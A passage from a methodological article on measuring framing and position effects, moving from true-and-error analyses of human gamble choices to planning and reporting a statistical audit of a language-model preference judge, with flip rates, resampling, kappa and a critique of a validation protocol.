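In both problems, moving from the riskier gamble to the safer one replaces a 10% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $4 with a 20% chance of $48. Under expected utility theory, which weights the value of each prize by its probability, anyone who prefers the safer gamble in one problem must also prefer the safer gamble in the other. The gambles differ between the problems, so these are not strictly two frames of one choice, but the statistical question is the same as it would be for two frames.

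When people answered the same problem twice, 22% changed their choice on Problem 1 and 18% did on Problem 2. Errors at those rates alone would lead about 20% of people to choose the safer gamble in one problem and the riskier gamble in the other, but about 61% did.

The fitted model estimated that 65% of people truly preferred the riskier gamble in Problem 1 and the safer one in Problem 2, while 3% had the opposite preferences. The error rates were 13% and 12%. Of the 107 people, 43 showed the more common pattern both times. The model predicted 41, but the best-fitting version without true reversals predicted only 21.

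The data also don't fit the assumption that all answers are independent draws from the same probabilities. Under that assumption, about 42 people would give the same pair of answers both times, but 67 did.

The evidence that true reversals occurred is stronger than the evidence for their exact share. When Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca let the error rate depend on which gamble a person truly preferred, the estimated share of true reversals fell from 68% to 51%, or 49% with a different measure of fit. This more flexible model fitted the data only slightly better, which gives little reason to prefer it but doesn't rule it out. Without true reversals, even the flexible model fitted poorly.

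They also reanalyzed a purer test of framing, in which 200 people chose between the same two gambles described in two ways. For example, one description gave an 11% chance of $1 million, and the other split it into a 10% chance and a 1% chance of the same prize. Errors alone could not explain how people's choices differed between the two descriptions.

### When the preference itself is random

In a random preference model, a person's preference varies, and each answer expresses the preference at that moment. Someone who picks x 89% of the time is therefore not making mistakes the other 11%. When people answer a single question twice, this model can fit the data exactly as well as the true-and-error model if choice probabilities can differ between people.

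Birnbaum argues that people's answers violate the independence assumption behind the usual tests of random preference models. Supporters of those models have disputed whether the violations replicate and whether his tests have the right false-positive rate. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) brings the two approaches closer together with a model in which true preferences drift over time and people also make errors.

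The choice of model can change the conclusion about a frame. Suppose that on 85% of comparisons, a person always picks x in one frame but picks it only 62.5% of the time in the other. Each frame is the stable one on half of these comparisons, and on the remaining 15% the person's answer never changes. Repeats then disagree 20% of the time in each frame, and verdicts from different frames disagree 32% of the time. Under the true-and-error model, these same rates implied a 20% reversal rate, yet the person's usual choice is the same in both frames on every comparison. Vardasbi and colleagues found a similar mixture of stable and unstable orders in language models.

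The full pattern of answers can distinguish the two explanations. When a labeler answers twice per frame, the true-and-error model with one error rate predicts that the two answers will disagree within both frames on 4% of comparisons, while the alternative predicts no such comparisons.

If the error rate can differ between orders, the true-and-error model can attribute all of labeler F's flips to errors, much as the correction by Wei and colleagues did. That is reasonable for finding out which option F prefers, but not if F's verdicts will train a reward model.

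For the same reason, an uneven split between primacy and recency flips does not prove that any true preference reversed. It shows that the choice probabilities differ between frames, but a difference in error rates could explain this. *True and error analysis instead of test of correlated proportions* (2023) criticizes conclusions from the standard test of such splits when the choices contain error.

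### Showing each person only one frame

Another way to avoid the memory problem is to show each person the question only once. Goldin and Reck explain what researchers can learn from this design in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (working paper 2018, journal article 2020). They also note that when people see both frames, the order of the frames may affect their choices.

In their hypothetical example, an internet company asks customers for permission to use their data. When the default is to refuse, 40% give permission. When the default is to agree, 65% do. Each customer sees only one version, and the method makes four assumptions:

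- The default does not affect what customers prefer.
- Which default a customer sees is unrelated to how they would choose, as it would be with random assignment.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
- The default never pushes anyone the wrong way, so nobody gives permission only when the default is to refuse.

The 40% who give permission against the default would also give it if agreeing were the default. The 35% who refuse against the default would refuse under either version. The remaining 25% (65% minus 40%) choose whatever the default is. Among the 75% whose choice doesn't depend on the default, 40/75, or about 53%, prefer to give permission.

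The choices of the other 25% do not reveal what they prefer, so we know only that between 40% and 65% of all customers prefer to give permission. Consistent choices can also be wrong, as Goldin and Reck acknowledge, because a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, can cause the same mistake in both frames.

If the default pushes some people toward the opposite choice, 25% is only the minimum share of customers who are inconsistent. Suppose that 60% of customers follow the default, 35% do the opposite, and 5% always give permission. The company would still see 65% give permission under one default and 40% under the other, but 95% of its customers would be inconsistent. A group that behaved like labeler M would show no difference, because its opposite leanings would cancel out.

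Suppose 90% of a group of people pick x when it is first and 60% pick it when it is second, matching labeler F's choice probabilities. Goldin and Reck's method gives an inconsistent share of 30%, while F's order flip rate is 42%. The table compares F, whose verdicts are independent draws, with a group in which each person has a fixed answer for each order and nobody picks x only when it is second.

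| Choice | F | People with fixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| x in both orders | 54% | 60% |
| x only when it is first | 36% | 30% |
| x only when it is second | 6% | 0% |
| y in both orders | 4% | 10% |
| Total that flip | 42% | 30% |

In both columns, x wins 90% of the time when it is first and 60% when it is second. But F's choices also vary by chance, and 6% of the time it picks x only when x is second. Subtracting one share from the other cancels these flips against an equal number in the other direction, so the 30-point difference is 12 points lower than F's 42% flip rate. The difference measures the net effect of order, while the flip rate counts every change of verdict, whatever the cause.

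The choice shares under the two orders don't determine the flip rate. If each person always gives the same answer for a given order, but changing the order can move some people against the overall trend, shares of 90% and 60% are compatible with any flip rate from 30% to 50%. A researcher who needs the flip rate has to show the same people both orders.

### Order effects among human annotators

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of model outputs in several languages, repeated a random 10% of its pairwise comparisons with the options swapped. On average, the humans and the language-model judge each gave the same verdict on more than 90% of the repeated pairs. The study concludes that both had very little position bias.

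An order flip rate below 10% means that neither order nor chance changed many answers. With no order effect and no ties, it would imply an error rate of at most about 5%. However, if the same people judged both versions, they may have remembered their first answers. People also declared more ties than the model judge, and stable ties can raise consistency.

The repeated pairs always had their options swapped, so they cannot show how many of the flips were due to chance. That would require unchanged repeats, which measure intra-annotator agreement, or how well annotators agree with their own earlier labels. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to separate different kinds of variation in labels. In the gamble experiment, about a fifth of people changed their answer when they saw the same problem again, which gives some idea of how large chance variation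 can be. That rate may not apply to comparing chatbot answers, which is a different task.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a data set of human preferences between chatbot responses, reports a 5.1% difference in how often annotators preferred each position. Among several possible explanations, it suggests that annotators may have favored the response they saw later. If the order was random and no annotator favored the first response, Goldin and Reck's method would attribute about 5% of the choices to position. If some did, the share would be higher.

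*HelpSteer2-Preference* contrasts this small difference with a position bias of 25% to 75% in GPT-4 and Claude. Those figures match the results of a test by Zheng and colleagues that used unusually close pairs, so the contrast is weak evidence that people are less biased than models on the same comparisons.

An even split between positions can also hide position bias. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred it more than 60% of the time. The study attributes the human figure to randomizing the positions. If the researchers shuffled the responses after people had voted, the human share would be close to 50% even if every voter had chosen the response they saw first. The model's share is informative about position bias because the model judged the responses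 in the shuffled order.

Some annotation projects try to limit order effects without measuring them. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), in which annotators evaluate several translations at once, shuffled the documents and let annotators revise their answers. Shuffling helps prevent one system from always benefiting from a favorable position, and revision lets annotators correct mistakes. But revision also makes the final answers depend on one another, so they would be a poor basis for estimating an error rate.

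## Planning and reporting a measurement

An audit of a preference labeler needs enough pairs to detect the effects that matter and enough repeats to separate them from chance. The worked example uses 4,000 calls to one language-model judge. Its results are invented, but the calculations apply to any judge.

### Eight verdicts on each pair

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a judge is steady enough to compare two chatbots. The developer picks 500 pairs of answers that resemble the ones the judge will face in use, since easier pairs would flatter every metric. Each pair appears in both orders and under two wordings of the instruction, which makes four frames. The judge has to pick one answer, with no ties, and does so twice in each frame:

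500 pairs × 2 orders × 2 wordings × 2 repeats = 4,000 calls

The developer turns off caching and randomly interleaves the frames so that a change on the provider's side doesn't look like an effect of order or wording.

The eight verdicts on a pair allow 28 comparisons. What differs between two verdicts determines which metric they contribute to.

| Order | Wording | Comparisons per pair | Metric |
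|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 4 | Repeat flip rate |
| Different | Same | 8 | Order flip rate |
| Same | Different | 8 | Paraphrase flip rate |
| Different | Different | 8 | Combined flip rate |

All four frames have repeats, so the repeat baseline covers both sides of every subtraction. The results might look like this.

| Metric (invented numbers) | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat flip rate | 6.0% | 4.4 to 7.6 |
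| Order flip rate | 15.0% | 12.2 to 17.8 |
| Paraphrase flip rate | 9.0% | 6.9 to 11.1 |
| Combined flip rate | 18.0% | 14.9 to 21.1 |
| Excess from order | 9.0 points | 6.3 to 11.7 |
| Excess from wording | 3.0 points | 1.2 to 4.8 |
| Positional preference score | −0.05 | −0.08 to −0.02 |

The repeat flip rate comes first because the other flip rates are hard to interpret without it. Two thirds of the paraphrase flips would have happened with the wording unchanged, compared with fewer than half of the order flips with the order unchanged. The judge slightly favors the first answer. If it did so equally on every pair, this would add only 0.25 percentage points (0.05 squared) to the order flip rate. The actual excess is 9 points, so order matters much more on some pairs than on others.

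These numbers are for a hypothetical judge that always picks the same answer on 380 of the 500 pairs. It picks whichever answer is shown first on 35 pairs and whichever is shown second on 10, changes its verdict with the wording on 15, and picks at random on the remaining 60.

With eight verdicts per pair, the developer can largely tell these groups apart. On a pair where the judge follows position, x wins all four verdicts in one order and y wins all four in the other. Coin tosses produce that pattern once in 128 attempts on average, so fewer than one of the 60 coin-toss pairs should show it. The groups will be harder to separate with real judges, because many of their choice probabilities lie between 0.5 and 1.

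### Resample pairs, not verdicts

If each pair supplied one order comparison, the standard error (the typical chance error) of a 15% flip rate on 500 independent pairs would be

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 500) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

Putting the audit's 4,000 order comparisons into the formula gives 0.6 points, which is far too small because the eight comparisons on each pair mostly agree. If the judge follows position on a pair, all eight are flips, and the last seven add almost no information.

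The remedy is to resample whole pairs:

1. Draw 500 pairs at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keep all eight verdicts on each pair together.
2. Recalculate every metric.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

For the imaginary judge, this gives a standard error of about 1.4 points for the order flip rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason. A formula can also account for related questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, used one and found standard errors up to three times as large as the naive ones. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes these clustered standard errors from a table of items.

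Pairs can also be related to one another. If the 500 pairs came from 100 questions with five pairs each, the developer should resample questions rather than pairs. Bellibatlu and colleagues drew their 130 preference items from only 68 questions. Resampling questions instead of items widened none of their pooled intervals by more than 0.002, but that was impossible to know without checking.

Extra repeats improve the precision of a flip rate only slightly. Eight verdicts per pair reduce the standard error of the order flip rate from 1.6 to 1.4 points. Using the same 4,000 calls on 2,000 pairs, with one verdict in each order, would reduce it to 0.8 points, but would provide no repeat baseline and no measurement of wording effects.

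Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. In an example from Miller, the probability of a correct answer is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, every probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples. A lower temperature can also change how much the judge depends on wording, so the test would measure a different judge from the one in use.

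To compare two judges, the developer should give both the same pairs and analyze the difference on each pair. If each judge's flip rate has a standard error of 1.4 points, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points when their results on individual pairs are uncorrelated and 1.4 points when the correlation is 0.5.

### The smallest detectable effect

A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level if the effect is about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). In this audit, the excess from wording has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the smallest detectable excess is about 2.5 points. The smallest detectable excess from order is about 3.8 points.

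Estimates quickly become uninformative as groups get smaller. Suppose 50 of the 500 pairs are about programming, and the excess from wording there is 1 point. With a tenth of the data, the standard error is about 2.8 points and the smallest detectable effect is 8 points. The 95% interval runs from about −4.6 to 6.6. That range includes both no effect and an effect twice the overall average, so it would be wrong to report that wording doesn't matter for programming questions.

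Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate that 36 of the 87 results they interpret individually are smaller than the effect the same data could reliably detect. They call these results uninformative rather than null. To conclude that there is no meaningful effect, a developer needs an interval narrow enough to rule out every effect that would matter, and should decide how large an effect must be to matter before seeing the results.

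### When one answer dominates

Cohen's kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the names x and y are assigned at random to the two answers in each pair, each wins about half the time and chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa then equals one minus twice the flip rate, so it adds no information beyond the flip rates. In this audit, kappa is 0.88 for repeats and 0.70 for a change of order.

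Now suppose x is always the new chatbot's answer and wins 85% of the verdicts. Chance agreement rises to 0.745, and the same two kappas fall to 0.76 and 0.41, although only the naming of the answers has changed. Reports of kappa therefore need to include the raw flip rates and each chatbot's share of wins.

Kappa is uninformative when the correct label is always the same. The standard way of loading RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs with a known better answer, always puts that answer in slot A. If a judge picks A on 95% of pairs, its observed agreement is 0.95, but chance agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is 0. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomizing the positions, and their judges then scored between 0.62 and 0.90.

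### Several models from one vendor

The 500 pairs are enough for conclusions about one judge, but a claim about judges in general needs a sample of judges. Models from the same vendor share training data and methods, so they may also share a sensitivity to wording.

Suppose the developer audits five judges. The excess from wording is 5, 6 and 7 points for three models from one vendor, and 1 and 2 points for single models from two others. Treating the five as independent gives an average of 4.2 points and a p-value of about 0.02. Averaging within each vendor first gives 6, 1 and 2. The overall average is then 3.0 points and the p-value is about 0.19, so the first result's significance came mostly from counting one vendor three times.

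In JudgeSense, allowing for shared vendors made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times as large.

Different vendors are not fully independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label the same 1,000 items and measured how often they made the same mistakes. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that k equally correlated judges are worth is

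k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. In the main tests, the judges classified the relationship between two sentences, but a pairwise preference task gave a similar result of 2.0 votes.

Bellibatlu and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to group judges by vendor. It also suggests that grouping by vendor may not be enough, since Kohli's judges came mostly from different vendors. However, Kohli measured shared mistakes, and judges that make the same mistakes don't necessarily change their verdicts under the same rewordings.

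### Refusals, unreadable output and ties

Shi and colleagues report a position consistency of 0.92 for Gemini-1.5-flash on DevBench, the highest of any judge in their main results. But 96% of its judgments failed, and they mark the result as invalid for lack of data. They calculate consistency from valid evaluations only. If the same failure rate applied to the experiment's 2,240 calls per judge, only about 90 succeeded, so at most 45 of the 1,120 pairs could have had a valid verdict in both orders. Anyone who copied the 0.92 without the failure rate would rank an almost unusable judge first.

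Even if only 5% of calls fail at random, just 66% of the pairs in the audit will have all eight verdicts. The developer can keep most of the data by using every comparison that has both verdicts, averaging within each pair, and then averaging over pairs.

Failures are rarely random, though. Suppose the imaginary judge answers "both are equally good" on its 60 coin-toss pairs, although the instruction allows only A or B. If the software discards those replies as unreadable, 440 pairs remain. The repeat flip rate falls from 6% to 0, and the order flip rate from 15% to 10.2%. The judge looks perfectly repeatable only because the coin-toss pairs were excluded.

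A better record has a separate category for each outcome. A tie is a verdict if the instruction allows one. Unreadable output is a completed answer that the software could not interpret, and a refusal means the judge declined to answer. In one JudgeSense test, combining refusals with unreadable output would have put Claude Sonnet 4.5's formatting failure rate at 41.7%, when it was 22.4% among the requests it attempted. Providers use different codes for refusals, so software that recognizes only one provider's code will misclassify refusals from the others.

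Bellibatlu and colleagues also report how often a judge refused under exactly one of two wordings. This rate is useful because a judge that answers under only one wording is sensitive to wording even if its verdicts never flip.

The effect of missing verdicts on the flip rate can be bounded. Suppose each pair is judged once in each order, each verdict has an independent 5% chance of being missing, and 15% of the complete pairs are flips. About 9.75% of pairs are then incomplete. The flip rate over all pairs is between 13.5%, if none of the incomplete pairs would have flipped, and 23.3%, if all of them would have. A range this wide is a reason to fix the failures before interpreting the flip rate.

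### Testing a validation protocol

Norman and colleagues propose what they call a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol, with five steps to complete before using a judge:

1. Report a chance-corrected measure, such as kappa, alongside raw agreement with human labels, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report position bias, |P(first) − 0.5|.
3. Measure test-retest reliability over at least three runs at temperature 0, with caching disabled.
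4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol would catch labeler D, which always gives the same answer when a prompt is repeated but has a position bias of 0.21. It would miss labeler M, even though both labelers have an order flip rate of 42%, because M favors the first response on some pairs and the second on others, and these preferences cancel to a position bias of 0.

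GPT-4o-mini, a real judge, similarly meets both thresholds on MT-Bench, with a test-retest reliability of 0.959 and a reported position bias of 0.047. Yet swapping the order of the responses changed 12.7% of its verdicts, while two runs in the same order disagreed on at most about 5%. On JudgeBench, swapping changed 38.0% of verdicts, and chance could explain at most about 12 percentage points of that. Test-retest reliability was lower on JudgeBench, at 0.896, but Norman and colleagues measured position bias only on MT-Bench.

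The 0.10 threshold is also ambiguous because the published bias values appear to be twice what the stated formula gives. If they are, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two judges that Norman and colleagues present as repeatable but severely biased, would both pass under the stated formula.

The 0.95 threshold is stricter than 95% agreement, because test-retest reliability here is measured with Krippendorff's alpha. With two equally common outcomes, an alpha of 0.95 means that two runs differ on 2.5% of comparisons. Two runs of the imaginary judge differ on 6%, so its alpha is about 0.88. Because that is below the threshold, step 5 would not require a position check, and a noisier judge shouldn't get a weaker test. Step 2 would still report the bias.

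A simple fix, which needs no extra calls, is to report the order flip rate in step 2 and compare it with the repeat flip rate from step 3. If a judge's alpha is above 0.95, chance can explain only two or three percentage points of its order flip rate, so a rate of 12.7% clearly shows order dependence even when the position bias is small. The protocol should also require intervals, and results for close pairs as well as for the whole test set.

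Chance correction is sensible, but the evidence for step 1 is weaker than it appears. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with human labels was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge, which Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement among three balanced labels. But with chance agreement of one third, a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of about 0.78, not the 0.48 they report. Their raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, while their kappa seems to include them. At that chance rate, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% raw agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. Ties therefore probably explain much of the gap, and a fair comparison would calculate both measures on the same items.

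### What to record

Someone repeating the audit needs the exact model version, and the name in the request does not always identify it. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that all their judges have pinned versions, but two of the names they sent end in "latest", which normally refers to the newest version. They also saved the model name that the provider returned with each call, which is a useful safeguard. The date also matters because providers can update a hosted model without announcing it. The company hosting the model matters too if it isn't the developer.

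The record should give the settings that took effect, not just the ones requested. In the JudgeSense experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 did not support an explicit temperature and ran at the provider's default, while the other 24 judges ran at 0. Verdicts can also change with the output length limit, restrictions on reasoning, and any agent software between the researcher and the model.

For every call, the audit should save the pair, the full instruction, the order of the answers, the repeat number and the time. It should also save the judge's complete reply, any refusal code, and the verdict the software extracted. With the original replies, another researcher can correct a parsing error or apply a different rule for ties without repeating the 4,000 calls.
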